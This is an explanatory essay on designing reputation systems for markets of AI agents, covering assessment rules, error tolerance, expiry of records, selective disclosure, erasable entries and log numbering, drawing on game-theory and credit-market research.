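Many agents will probably ask a language model to do the judging. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on 43,200 short descriptions of a donor helping or refusing to help another person. Each description included the recipient's reputation, and the model had to call the donor good or bad. The researchers varied the names, the wording and the kind of help.

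All the models except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping a good person and disapproved of refusing to help one. Most also approved of helping a bad person, but their views on refusing to do so ranged from disapproval, as under scoring, to approval, as under simple standing. Newer versions tended to be closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, and Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed no clear rule. The gender and cultural background suggested by the names also influenced nearly all the models, and the situation influenced them even more.

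Pires and colleagues simulated how these verdicts would affect cooperation among 100 agents that all used the same rule, with b = 5c and 1% errors. Under public assessment, donors helped in about 96% of encounters with stern judging, 75% with simple standing, 51% with scoring and 24% with shunning. Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts therefore produced the most cooperation of any model's when agents shared verdicts, but almost none when agents judged privately. Claude 3.5 Haiku's verdicts, which were close to scoring, produced moderate cooperation in both settings.

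Prompting was of limited help. Telling the models that their verdicts would influence others and that their goal was to maximise cooperation moved every model in that test towards scoring. Scoring is sensible when judgments are private, but when verdicts are shared it gives little more than half the cooperation of stern judging. An operator who wants a particular rule should spell it out or, better, have the model extract the facts of each deal and let a program apply the rule.

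These models are old, and their successors may judge differently. Still, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged mostly by the action alone in the three-player test described earlier. The simulations assume that everybody consults the same model. In a real market, agents would use several, which is the situation of X and Y with more rules.

### Choosing a judge

When a program can read the outcome of a dealing from the log entries, a published rule that anyone can run seems the best choice. It takes very few resources to run, there is no judge to bribe, and all readers get the same verdict from the same checkpoint. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) characterises every rule that is stable under public assessment, including when actions or verdicts contain errors, so a designer can choose from more than the leading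 eight. Staying looks safer than stern judging in a market with many cheats, and it does far less damage if readers start to judge for themselves. If agents often refuse partners in good standing under the rule, the rule is failing, because those agents have either stopped using it or learned something about the partners that it misses.

A central scorer is worth using when somebody has to weigh evidence. It should have at least two judges who look at different deals, and it should publish its reasons so that outsiders can regularly rejudge a sample of old cases. Outsiders will normally disagree with a few rulings, but a disagreement rate well above the scorer's known error rate is a warning sign, especially if the mistakes favour the agents that pay it the most.

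If each reader judges the recorded actions separately, no institution is needed and a briber has no single target. This is tolerable where readers judge mainly by the action itself, as under scoring, but dangerous under stern judging. An operator can check whether the judging still works by collecting several readers' verdicts on the same agents. If honest agents and proven cheats receive nearly the same share of good verdicts, it has stopped working. The rate at which readers agree is a poor measure, because two readers who each approve of 80% of agents at random will still agree 68% of the time.

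## Allowing for errors and letting old entries lapse

Readers who agree on a rule must still decide how much one bad entry should count, because honest agents get bad entries too. A payment may time out, a tool may return yesterday's data, or a gateway may log a late delivery as missing. Game theorists call such accidents noise. Noise includes execution errors, where an agent means to cooperate but defects, and recording errors, where the log shows a defection that didn't happen.

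Suppose each dealing goes wrong in this way with probability 2%, independently of the others. After 100 dealings, an agent that always tries to cooperate has no recorded defections with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, and fewer than three with probability 68%. After 1,000 dealings it expects 20, and the chance of fewer than three is about one in 2.6 million. Every honest agent that keeps dealing will therefore eventually exceed any fixed allowance. With an allowance of 30, about 99% of honest agents would stay within the limit for their first 1,000 dealings, but an agent that planned to stop after 100 could cheat in more than a quarter of them without penalty.

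### GrimK, a fixed allowance in equilibrium

Clark and colleagues worked out what such an allowance can achieve when agents see only first-order records. Each agent has a counter that starts at 0 and rises by 1 with every recorded defection. An agent that cooperates is still recorded as defecting with probability ε. Once its counter reaches K, an agent is permanently in bad standing. Two agents cooperate if both are in good standing, and otherwise both defect. Agents leave at random and are replaced by newcomers with a counter of 0. The strategy is called GrimK because it is a tolerant form of "grim trigger", in which a single defection leads to permanent defection in return.

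The counter doesn't take context into account, so an agent also gets a mark for refusing a known cheat, and honest agents use up their allowance by punishing others. If the limit K is too low, nearly all long-lived agents end up in bad standing. If it is too high, a newcomer can defect safely until it gets near the limit. An agent one mark short of the limit ought to defect against a partner in bad standing, but doing so would end its own good standing.

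The share of agents in good standing is μ, and payoffs are scaled as before, so that mutual cooperation gives each agent 1, cheating a cooperator gains g and cooperating with a defector loses l. Agents are assumed to live long and rarely make errors. If an agent one mark short of the limit cooperates with a bad partner, it loses l but stays in good standing until it meets another bad partner. Before then it meets μ/(1 − μ) good partners on average and earns 1 from each. It will defect, as the strategy requires, only if μ/(1 − μ) is less than l, so μ must be below l/(1 + l).

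A newcomer that cheats a good partner gets an extra mark, which brings its bad standing closer and again means μ/(1 − μ) fewer cooperative encounters. But only a share 1 − μ of newcomers last long enough to reach the limit, so the expected loss is μ. Cheating therefore leaves a newcomer worse off if g is below μ.

Both conditions can hold only if g < l/(1 + l). Clark and colleagues prove that a well-chosen K can then produce any μ between the two bounds. With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, the ceiling is 0.714. Partners cooperate only if both are in good standing, so even at the ceiling they cooperate in only 51% of encounters. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, show that no other rule with permanent bad standing exceeds this ceiling in the same limit, including one based on the fraction of defections instead of the number. Interleaving several games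 can exceed it, but requires a more complicated rule.

The donation game does not meet the condition, because g and l both equal c/(b − c), and l/(1 + l) is always smaller than l. With b = 3 and c = 1, the condition would require 0.5 to be less than 0.33. As shown earlier, first-order records cannot support cooperation in any strict equilibrium of this game, whatever the values of b and c.

The records agents start with also matter. In one example by Clark and colleagues, agents stay for five dealings on average and 2% of attempts to cooperate go wrong. With K = 1, only 25% of agents are in good standing in the long run. With K = 2, the share settles at 99% if every record starts clean, but at 65% if everyone starts in bad standing. An operator that launches a log by importing old complaints could get stuck with the worse result.

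### Rules that let an agent recover

A designer can replace the fixed allowance with a maximum rate of defections, or with a sliding window that covers only recent dealings. The table assumes a 2% error rate.

| Rule for good standing | Honest agents who pass after 100 dealings | After 1,000 | What a careful cheat can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 defections ever | 68% | Almost none | Cheat twice |
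| Defections in at most 5% of all dealings | 98% | Nearly all | Cheat 31 times in a row after 1,000 honest dealings |
| At most 3 defections in the last 50 dealings | 98% | 98% | Use up whatever allowance errors have left, about 2 per 50 |

The window seems the best of these. An agent that defects in 10% of its dealings fails the test about 75% of the time, and a long good history doesn't excuse new defections. But the designer has to decide whether the window covers a number of dealings or a period of time. If it covers the last 50 dealings, an agent that fails can't renew its record when nobody will deal with it, unless the log also counts refused encounters. If it covers the last 30 days, an owner with several agents can leave the one that defected idle until its record clears.

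A reader can also sample the record. Penn Today describes work by teams under the biologists Joshua Plotkin and Corina Tarnita, in which a reputation summarises several actions instead of one and the rule of thumb is "look twice, forgive once". If a reader checks two random past dealings and condemns an agent only when both are defections, an honest agent with a 2% error rate is condemned in one lookup out of 2,500. An agent that cheats half the time is condemned in one out of four, and that chance is a weak deterrent unless partners look often.

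With second-order records, bad standing can be temporary. In a proof by Clark and colleagues, an agent in bad standing returns to good standing once its record shows M further rounds of mutual defection. M has to be large enough to deter cheating but small enough that most agents are in good standing at any moment. For example, consider the donation game with b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.95 and 2% errors, where only an agent that defected on a cooperator is penalised. If p is the share of agents in good standing, errors move 0.02p² of the population into bad standing each round, and 1/M of the agents in bad standing return to good standing. The share p is stable when these flows are equal, so 0.02p² = (1 − p)/M.

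| Rounds of refusal per bad entry (M) | Agents in good standing | Future loss from a bad entry | Share of cheating the log must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1.8 | 57% |
| 3 | 95% | 4.8 | 22% |
| 10 | 85% | 11.3 | 11% |

Permanent bad standing works much worse the longer agents last. In the long run, 77% of agents are in good standing if newcomers replace them after an average of 20 dealings, but only 20% are if they last 1,000. Three rounds of bad standing looks sensible here, since it leaves a wide margin for missing entries and does honest agents little harm.

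Under stern judging, an agent regains its standing by helping a good partner once, which Pacheco and colleagues call "prompt forgiving". This works when all dealings are the same size. If they aren't, a seller can cheat on a large order and regain its standing by honouring a tiny one, so the cooperation required should be in proportion to the offence. An agent that is refused forever loses 38 in ordinary dealings, so no refusal rule can deter it from a fraud that saves it 50, and large deals therefore need deposits or staged payment.

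Repair wastes less than refusal. Suppose an offender can clear a bad entry by paying its victim 3, the benefit it failed to deliver. A cheat that saved 1 then ends up 2 worse off, and the victim recovers its loss. In a round of mutual refusal, the offender and its partner each lose 2, and the victim gets nothing. Offenders will pay only if they would lose more than 3 by staying in bad standing. In the example this requires M = 2 or more, because they lose just 1.8 from one round of refusal and about 3.4 from two. The parties should fix the amount in the signed terms. Otherwise, under three rounds of refusal, a victim whose consent is needed to clear the entry could demand almost 4.8. Offenders lose nothing by apologising without payment, so cheats would do it as readily as honest agents.

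### Why exact dates can undo a punishment

Some ways of letting records lapse work better than others. *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2019) studies a large market where lenders and borrowers meet at random and records of default expire after a limited time. Lenders are meant to exclude a defaulter until its record clears. If they can see exactly when each default happened, exclusion breaks down in every equilibrium that survives small private differences in payoffs.

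The threat of exclusion can stop deterring cheating if buyers can see when a bad entry will lapse. Suppose a job costs the seller 1, sells for 1.6 and is worth 2.5 to the buyer, who pays first. Buyers refuse any seller that cheated in the last five rounds. A seller that cheats saves 1 but loses future profits worth 2.6, so sellers deliver. A seller whose bad entry will lapse after this round has as much to lose by cheating as one with a clean record, so it will deliver too, and a buyer that can see the date should buy from it. That shortens the exclusion to four rounds, which still costs a cheating seller 2.1, and the same argument then applies to the seller one round behind. The exclusion keeps shrinking until it lasts only one round. Cheating then loses a seller only 0.57 in future profits, so every seller cheats.

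Bhaskar and Thomas's remedy is to give lenders a coarser record. Suppose, similarly, that buyers learn only whether a seller cheated in the last five rounds. A seller that cheated one or two rounds ago would cheat again if anyone bought from it, because it faces exclusion for most of the next five rounds anyway. If the sellers marked as cheaters are spread evenly over the five rounds, two in five would cheat, and a job worth 2.5 when done honestly would be worth only 1.5 on average. That is below the price, so buyers refuse all marked sellers, which keeps the threat of exclusion credible.

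A public log that timestamps every entry shows readers the exact dates. An operator that wants to reveal less detail has to hide the entries and let agents prove only a yes-or-no answer about them.

### Lapsed entries and deleted entries

An entry lapses when the assessment rule stops counting it, which is different from deleting it so that readers can no longer see it. On a permanent log, expiry is only a convention, since anyone can still read the old defection and act on it (legal duties to erase data are a separate matter). Consumer credit provides the best evidence on how readers behave, because laws in many countries remove old defaults from credit reports on a fixed date.

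In the United States, credit bureaus must drop a personal bankruptcy after ten years. *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market* (Musto, 2004) followed 44,000 people with a past bankruptcy on their reports. The effect of removal was strongest for those who already looked creditworthy, with scores in the 40th to 50th percentile. When the bankruptcy vanished, their scores jumped past another 19% of the population on average, and their card limits rose by $1,800, which implies that lenders had not been ignoring old bankruptcies voluntarily. These people later had lower scores and more missed payments than others who had started with equal scores.

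The law also binds only the bureaus. Musto notes that a card company could apparently still refuse someone over a 12-year-old bankruptcy it had recorded itself. It might well want to, since *Bad Credit, No Problem* reports that hidden bankruptcies are still strongly correlated with bad credit outcomes, although they don't predict how people fare at work. It may therefore be right to count an old entry for some purposes and not others.

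Deletion can also hurt people with nothing to hide. In 2012, Chile made its credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, 21% of adults. Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2019) estimated in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* how this changed the default risk banks could predict for each borrower. Borrowing rose by about 12% among people who now looked safer and fell by 6.4% among those who now looked riskier, typically people without defaults who otherwise resembled defaulters. The second group was larger, and total borrowing fell by 3.5%. Three years later, nearly as many people had defaults on record as before the deletion.

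The costs are not always so large. Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2022) find in *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* that removing bankruptcies from American credit reports substantially benefited former bankrupts at a modest cost. Bos and Liberman found in *The Labor Market Impacts of Credit Market Information* that people in Sweden whose defaults disappeared from their records earlier were more likely to have a job and earned more.

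All of these laws apply to everyone after a fixed time or on a fixed date. Letting agents choose which of their own entries to erase is far worse for cooperation. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) shows that if agents can do this and partners see only an agent's own past actions, no strict equilibrium of any prisoner's dilemma includes any cooperation.

### When a reader will honour an expiry date

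Suppose the entries stay readable, but the published rule is to ignore any defection older than some limit. An agent then meets a partner whose only recorded defection is past that limit. Whether the agent ignores that defection depends on what it would lose by refusing to cooperate.

In the donation game, a reader saves 1 by refusing to cooperate. But if the partner cooperates, the log records that the reader defected on a cooperator in good standing, and the reader loses 4.8 if the penalty is three rounds of refusal. Let x be the chance that the partner will defect, given everything the reader knows about it, including the old entry. The reader honours the expiry date if 4.8(1 − x) is more than 1, which requires x to be below 79%. If the penalty is a single round of refusal, the limit is 44%. One old defection will seldom make a partner look that unreliable, so readers should usually honour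 the date.

Agents will ignore expired entries only if they expect those who later judge them to do the same. If later readers will count a partner's old defection and excuse an agent for refusing to cooperate with that partner, refusing becomes the better choice. Ignoring old entries and counting them are both self-sustaining conventions, so the expiry date should be built into the program that computes everyone's standing, not left to each reader.

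Buyers are harder to bind, because a rule that lets them walk away freely doesn't penalise them for avoiding a seller. In the earlier sale, a buyer pays 1.6 for something worth 2.5, so it should buy if the chance of delivery is at least 64%. It would probably still buy from a seller with one lapsed offence if there were no other seller. But if a seller with a clean record charges the same price, the buyer will choose that seller even if it expects it to be only slightly more reliable. In a competitive market, an old entry therefore keeps hurting its owner for as long as buyers can see it and it has any predictive value. An operator that wants buyers to forget the entry has to hide it from them or wait until it no longer predicts anything.

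### Copies, updates and retraining

All of this assumes that the agent behind an old entry is the one the reader is about to deal with, which is often doubtful for software.

An owner might run 1,000 copies of an agent under one name. If each copy handles 100 dealings and 2% of them go wrong, the log will show about 2,000 errors under that name, so allowing a fixed number of errors no longer works. Limiting the error rate still works, but a rate measured over the last 50 dealings might cover only a few minutes. Errors are also no longer independent, because one bug can affect every copy in the same hour and fill those 50 dealings with errors. If each copy has its own name instead, a defection by one is evidence about all the others that run the same model with the same instructions. Readers can use that evidence only if log entries include a fingerprint of the model and the instructions.

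Updates raise the question of whether a new version should inherit the old one's record. For years, Apple's App Store reset an app's overall rating with every update, and *The App Updating Conundrum* (Gutt, Neumann and colleagues, 2019) concludes that developers could use updates strategically. *Platform Design Can Stifle Innovation* describes how developers of bad apps could escape a poor rating by releasing an update, while a good niche app might need weeks to rebuild its rating, which gave its developer a reason not to fix bugs. In 2017 Apple let developers choose whether to reset. That helps good developers, but it makes a reset a warning sign, because the developers with the worst ratings have the most to gain from one.

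One purpose of a bad entry in an agent's log is to deter the agent's owner, who chose the model, wrote the instructions and will profit from the next version. This deterrence doesn't depend on which software is running, so any refusal period still outstanding should carry over when the agent is updated. Otherwise an owner could cut the period short by changing one line of a prompt.

The entry is also evidence about how the software behaves, and that evidence becomes outdated when the software changes. Readers should estimate the new version's error rate from that version's dealings. Over 50 dealings, the window above passes 98% of versions that err 2% of the time but only 25% of those that err 10% of the time. Until the new version has that many dealings, the owner's history with earlier updates is probably the best guide, and small deals are the safest way to gather evidence.

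*Memory and markets* (Kovbasiuk and Spagnolo, 2024) models sellers whose quality changes over time. When average quality is low, keeping all records indefinitely eventually makes trade collapse, while deleting records appropriately can sustain it. Welfare is highest when positive records are kept briefly and negative ones for a long but limited time. For agents, that would mean counting an old version's successes only briefly and its failures for longer, though not forever.

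An agent's behaviour can change while its owner's version label for it stays the same. A provider may update a hosted model without telling the owner, and an agent that keeps notes on past dealings can change a little every day. The provider would have to sign the model's identity into each log entry to make its updates visible. For gradual changes, the only protection is to let entries lapse after a short time.

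## Dealing with agents that withhold part of their history

An entry affects an agent's standing only if readers see it, but a designer may not want them to see everything. A public list of a freight agent's deals, for example, would reveal to rivals who its customers are and what they pay. One alternative is selective disclosure, which keeps entries private and lets each agent choose which authentic entries to show a partner.

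### Why silence should give an agent away

Suppose five sellers have delivered on 95%, 85%, 75%, 55% and 30% of their past deals. A job is worth 2.5 to a buyer if the seller delivers, and competing buyers offer 2.5 times the chance of delivery. Each seller shows either its whole record or nothing. If all five stay silent, buyers expect the average rate of 68% and offer each seller 1.70. The three best sellers would get higher offers by showing their records: 2.38, 2.13 and 1.88. Once they do, the two silent sellers average 42.5%, and the offer to them drops to 1.06. The 55% seller then gains by disclosing too, since its record would bring an offer of 1.38. Only the 30% seller stays silent, and buyers can work out its rate from its silence.

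Economists call this unraveling and trace it to separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. The argument implies that voluntary disclosure should work as well as mandatory disclosure, because everyone but the worst discloses and readers can identify the worst by their silence.

Sellers face pressure to disclose only if buyers know that a silent seller has a record to show. If many silent sellers are newcomers, a cheat can pass as one of them. Disclosure must also cost little. If showing a record cost 0.4, the 55% seller would stay silent, since disclosing would raise its offer by only 0.31. Finally, buyers must distrust silent sellers. If half of the buyers kept offering silent sellers 1.70, the 30% seller would get 1.23 on average by staying silent and 0.75 by disclosing.

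A better record must also lead to better treatment. If the price were fixed at 1.6, buyers would need only a 64% chance of delivery. The average chance of delivery among five silent sellers is higher than that, so buyers would accept all of them and no seller would have a reason to disclose.

### Whether people distrust silence

In *Voluntary versus mandatory information disclosure in the sequential prisoner's dilemma*, Kirchsteiger, Lenaerts and Suchon (2024) tested the argument on 386 people in Brussels and Lille. Participants played 30 periods with changing partners, always in the same role. The first mover could take a safe payment or enter a prisoner's dilemma by making a move, to which the second mover replied. Second movers committed in advance to a reply to each possible move, so a bad partner could not damage their records. A record gave the share of past periods in which the second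 mover had chosen to cooperate with a cooperator, and the share in which they had chosen to cooperate with a defector.

In some sessions first movers always saw this record, and in others the second mover decided whether to show it. Two further versions added a 10% chance that a record would fail to arrive.

| Second mover's record | Both cooperated | First movers cooperated | Second movers would repay cooperation | Second movers chose to disclose |
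|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 28.9% | 35.8% | – |
| Mandatory | 26.4% | 42.0% | 53.3% | – |
| Voluntary | 23.6% | 36.7% | 53.0% | 61.9% |
| Mandatory, 10% lost | 15.7% | 32.6% | 36.5% | – |
| Voluntary, 10% lost | 21.3% | 33.4% | 47.3% | 55.6% |

Voluntary disclosure did about as well as mandatory disclosure. The differences were not statistically significant, although the sample was only large enough to reliably detect differences of about ten points or more. Second movers with better records were more likely to show them.

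First movers were right to distrust second movers who withheld their records. Under voluntary disclosure, first movers cooperated 45.6% of the time when they saw a record and about 19% of the time when they did not. Under mandatory disclosure, where a record could be missing only by chance, the drop was much smaller, from 37.3% to 27.3%. The degree of their distrust was also about right. With reliable transmission, second movers who withheld their records would have repaid cooperation 35% of the time. From period 10 on, first movers cooperated with them 17.7% of the time, close to the 20.9% for partners whose records showed a repayment rate between 30% and 40%.

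Lost records reduced cooperation more than the choice to withhold did. When disclosure was mandatory but 10% of records were lost, second movers were hardly more cooperative than with no records at all. Kirchsteiger and colleagues suggest that people give too much weight to small chances, here the chance that a bad record will not arrive. In the usual example, a 10% chance of escaping notice in each encounter lowers the future loss from cheating only from 38 to 34.2, so an agent that does this arithmetic should barely change its behavior.

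Kamei (2019), in *Voluntary Disclosure of Information and Cooperation in Simultaneous-Move Economic Interactions*, got a less encouraging result. In each of 20 periods, two students simultaneously decided how many of their 20 tokens to put into a joint account. Each token contributed returned 0.8 to both students, so each earned more by keeping a token than by contributing it. From the second period on, students could show their new partner what they had contributed in the previous period.

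Contributions averaged 20% of the tokens without disclosure, 38% with free voluntary disclosure and 58% with mandatory disclosure. When disclosure was voluntary and free, students disclosed in only about half of the cases, and those who hid earned more than those who disclosed. When disclosure cost one token, the disclosure rate fell to 23% and contributions to 30%. Part of the gap between voluntary and mandatory disclosure may come from the design. The mandatory version had only 24 participants, in fixed groups of six, so each pair met about four times. Most sessions of the voluntary version had 12 people, and a pair met about twice.

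In an experiment Kamei published in 2017, players could hide their identities instead of their actions. Some hid and defected. When hiding cost 40% of the gain from defecting, almost everyone revealed their identities and cooperated.

The main difference between the experiments is probably who had a record to protect. In the experiment by Kirchsteiger and colleagues, only second movers had one, so a first mover could turn away a silent partner without later consequences. In Kamei's, both partners had records, so a student who contributed little to a silent partner had a worse entry to show next time. Records were also harder to interpret, since a low contribution might have been a response to a bad partner. The option to avoid a partner seems to matter less. Kirchsteiger and colleagues ran an online version without it, and voluntary disclosure again roughly matched mandatory disclosure, though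 only 9 of 17 groups finished.

An assessment rule should excuse an agent that refuses to cooperate with a partner that withholds its history, just as it excuses one that refuses to cooperate with a known cheat. Letting agents choose their partners also helps. When Kamei's software paired participants who disclosed their histories with each other, they earned more than those who hid theirs.

The least encouraging evidence comes from games in which people disclose a fact they did not choose. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders could pass on or withhold private information. They withheld unfavorable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough unless they got repeated feedback. Kirchsteiger and colleagues tested whether people learned faster in their own experiment because a record covered all past choices. When they reran it with records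 that showed only the latest choice, voluntary disclosure still did about as well. Their remaining explanation is that people think differently about disclosing their own conduct than about disclosing a random number. This matters less for software agents, because a designer can write an assessment rule that counts withheld records against an agent.

### When agents can drop entries one at a time

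An agent that must show all of its history or none of it reveals something by refusing, but an agent that can leave out single entries looks the same as one that never had them. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, a paper by the economist Harry Pei, shows how much this damages cooperation.

In Pei's model, as in Clark and colleagues', agents meet at random and newcomers replace those that leave, but each agent may erase any entries from its record before meeting its next partner. The partner sees the remaining entries, but not how many were erased or how long the agent has been active. Pei separates two reasons for discounting the future that the discount factor δ usually combines: an agent may not survive to the next round, and it may value a later payoff less even if it does. Pei proves that, for any fixed level of the second, the share of encounters in which agents cooperate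 falls to zero in every equilibrium as the chance of surviving each round approaches 1.

The proof uses an agent's continuation value, the total payoff it can expect from the next round on. An agent can always defect, erase the new entry and meet its next partner with its current record, so its continuation value can never fall. The threat of losing future cooperation therefore cannot deter defection, and an agent has reason to cooperate only if doing so raises its continuation value. In the donation game, each act of cooperation costs c, so it must raise that value by at least c/δ. But no agent can earn more than b per round, so the value cannot keep rising.

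With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.95, the continuation value lies between 0 and 60, and each act of cooperation must raise it by at least 1.05. An agent can therefore be expected to cooperate at most 57 times in its life. The proof turns this into a ceiling on cooperation in the whole population:

| Average number of rounds an agent lasts | Highest possible share of cooperation |
|---|---|
| 100 | 44% |
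| 1,000 | 5.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |

Actual cooperation may be far below these ceilings. If we consider only equilibria that survive small private differences in payoffs, first-order records support no cooperation in the donation game, no matter how long agents last. The same is true of any prisoner's dilemma in which an agent gains at least as much by defecting against a defector as by defecting against a cooperator. When agents could not erase entries, first-order records worked because agents gained more by defecting against defectors than against cooperators.

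In games where cheating a cooperator gains more, some cooperation can survive if agents' lifespans are neither too long nor too short. Newcomers cooperate until they have one good entry, then defect against everyone, and other newcomers still cooperate with them. There seems to be little reason to build a log to support this.

The main theorem also covers agents that choose separately for each partner which entries to show, and agents that can erase only their newest entry. It still holds if partners see only a count of each kind of entry, and if agents can erase entries only some of the time, as long as the probability that they can erase is above a certain cutoff.

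Adding entries causes the opposite problem. An agent that can add entries but not remove them could give itself today any record it might show tomorrow, so its continuation value can never rise. Only the fear of a fall can motivate it to cooperate. If the log sometimes records cooperation as defection and vice versa, cooperators suffer these falls too, and long-lived agents again almost never cooperate. With 2% errors in both directions, though, the limit rises from 57 acts of cooperation to about 2,800.

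When the log is exact, agents can cooperate with everyone whose record contains no defection and refuse everyone else. An honest agent never gets a bad entry, so its value never has to fall, and a cheat cannot offset a bad entry with good ones.

### Old cheats that look like young honest sellers

*Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) shows that the same ability to erase also undermines honest sellers, using a model of one seller and a long line of buyers. An honest seller always delivers good work and never erases anything. Any other seller does whatever is most profitable, and can erase an entry for less than good work would cost. Each buyer places a large order if it thinks good work is likely enough, and a small one otherwise.

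Suppose that nobody can erase entries, that 1% of sellers are honest, and that a buyer needs to think good work is at least 64% likely. Each good delivery to a buyer who thinks it less likely multiplies the estimated chance that the seller is honest by more than 1/0.64. Ten such deliveries raise that chance from 1% to above 86%. An eleventh would raise it past 100%, which is impossible, so a seller that always delivers good work meets at most ten doubtful buyers. Even a dishonest seller therefore has good reason to imitate an honest one.

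Erasing removes most of this benefit. Suppose half of all sellers are honest and sellers last 1,000 rounds on average. Each dishonest seller delivers five times, then cheats every round and erases the evidence. At any moment, nearly all dishonest sellers show exactly five good entries. Only about one honest seller in 1,000 does, because an honest seller's record has that length for just one round. A buyer who sees five good entries is therefore almost certainly dealing with a cheat.

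Pei proves that a seller can win buyers' trust with a long enough clean record. But if sellers last long enough, building that record takes so long that their payoff in every equilibrium is close to what they would earn if no buyer ever trusted them. This holds even if most sellers are honest. Such a seller therefore gains almost nothing by promising never to erase anything if buyers have any doubt that it will keep the promise.

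Pei (2026) shows in an online appendix that reputation recovers if erasing an entry costs more than doing good work. Reputation still fails if buyers arrive irregularly or if some of them never leave a review. An honest seller's record then understates how many deals it has made, and buyers still cannot tell an old cheat from a young honest seller.

### Victims who keep quiet

Agents that haven't cheated can also have a reason to hide entries. *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) studies a community in which partners meet repeatedly and news of cheating spreads only if members pass it on. Members can hide past encounters but cannot invent them.

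Suppose three members, Ann, Bob and Carol, meet in pairs. At each meeting, both choose an effort a, which costs them a² and gives their partner a + a². If both make the same effort, each gains a, and one that shirks while the other works gains a + a². Suppose also that all future meetings with one partner are worth as much as two meetings today. A pair that relies only on its own relationship can sustain an effort of 2, because at that level the extra gain from shirking, a² = 4, equals the future loss, 2a. If everyone were forced to reveal everything, a cheat would lose both partners, and the three could sustain an effort of 4.

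Suppose members can choose what to reveal and shun cheats forever. If victims always told the truth, the three could sustain an effort of about 2.57. But suppose Ann cheats Bob, and Bob then meets Carol, who hasn't heard about it. If Bob tells her, the two of them have only each other left as partners and fall back to an effort of 2, which gives him a total payoff of 6. If he keeps quiet, Carol works at 2.57, and he can shirk and gain 9.18. Bob therefore hides that Ann cheated him. Ali and Miller prove in general that when members can withhold information this way, permanent shunning does no better than pairs of partners acting on their own.

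Forgiveness gives Bob a reason to stay honest. If the community will eventually readmit Ann, Bob can expect to work with her again, and cheating Carol would delay that because he would have to wait for forgiveness himself. With the numbers above, Ali and Miller's condition for temporary shunning to beat permanent shunning holds in any community of four or more. Honest errors are another reason to let bad standing end.

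The problem also depends on who can gain by cheating. In *Communication and Cooperation in Markets* (Ali and Miller, 2022), truthful reporting limits the volume of trade when both sides have an immediate reason to cheat, but not when only one does. If payment is guaranteed, only the seller can cheat, so buyers' reports should be more reliable.

Ali and Miller also describe a remedy that a shared log can provide. Before dealing, two partners sign and time-stamp a statement that they intend to deal, and send it to a public repository. Everyone then knows the encounter took place, so silence about it is suspicious and permanent shunning works again. The signed terms that both agents post before payment serve this purpose.

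Readers of the log should hold a missing outcome against both parties until one of them posts evidence. This makes it much harder to bribe a victim into silence, because the victim could then lose as much as 38 by staying quiet. The parties could still agree to post a false report of success. Ali and Miller note that their remedy fails if the meeting is the only thing anyone can verify.

### Numbering the entries

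Pei's proof requires that an agent can defect today and show tomorrow's partner the same record as before. A log can prevent this by numbering each agent's deals. The signed terms of a deal include both agents' next numbers, so each agent uses up a number before anyone knows how the deal will end. With each checkpoint, the operator publishes every agent's latest number, and witnesses check that no number has gone down or skipped ahead.

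Suppose a seller has made 20 deals and shows all 20. It then cheats and withholds entry 21. The next buyer sees 20 entries but a latest number of 21, so withholding the entry doesn't restore the seller's earlier record. The seller's continuation value can now fall, so the threat of losing future trade can deter cheating again. Numbering also helps buyers distinguish old sellers that cheat from new honest ones, since a seller that shows five entries out of 700 is clearly not new. A registration date would help less, because an agent with an early date and few entries might just have been idle.

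Numbering log entries helps only if readers count the missing ones. Suppose a seller has defected in 5 of its last 50 deals and hides those five entries. A reader that ignores gaps sees 45 good deals and no bad ones. A reader that fills each gap with the market's average, say 2% defections, expects 0.1 defections instead of 5. A reader that counts every gap as a defection gets 5 in 50, the same as if the seller had shown everything. Under this last rule, hiding a bad entry gains the seller nothing, and hiding a good one lowers its standing. This is unraveling applied to single entries, and it doesn't require people to be suspicious if the program that computes standing applies the rule.

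The seller's latest entry number has to come from a recent checkpoint. A seller that cheated on Tuesday could present Monday's checkpoint, which gives the number as 20, and its 20 earlier entries would look like a complete history. Readers should get the checkpoint from the log or its witnesses, not from the seller, and reject old ones. If the operator publishes a checkpoint every hour, a seller can still cheat several buyers within the hour, so before a large deal the buyer needs to query directly for terms the seller has signed since the last checkpoint.

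### Gaps that numbering does not close

A deal without signed terms has no number, so an agent that cheats in one leaves its record unchanged, as in Pei's proof. A cautious partner can refuse to deal without terms, however. Pei's extension to agents that can only sometimes erase entries suggests that a few deals outside the log need not destroy cooperation, because cooperation is proved to collapse only when the chance of erasing is above the cutoff. The danger is greatest in markets where trading off the log is normal, since a buyer that insists on terms may find no seller.

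A seller can also hide cheating by using several logs. It could make 100 deals in each of three logs, cheat in only one, and show buyers the other two, where the numbering is complete. To prevent this, each agent should number all its deals with a single counter, whichever log they go into. A seller that uses two logs must then either leave visible gaps in both or reuse a number. If it signs two deals with the same number, the two signatures together prove the reuse, but somebody has to compare the logs to find them. None of this helps if the seller can trade under a second name.

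Honest agents will also have gaps in their histories. A log may lose an entry, or a customer may insist on secrecy, though in that case the agent might still be able to prove that the deal went well without showing the entry. Suppose 2% of an honest agent's deals go wrong and another 2% leave an innocent gap. If readers count gaps as defections and accept up to three bad entries in the last 50 deals, 86% of honest agents pass, compared with 98% when there are no gaps. If they accept up to five, nearly 99% pass, but a careful cheat can defect about three times in 50 deals instead of twice.

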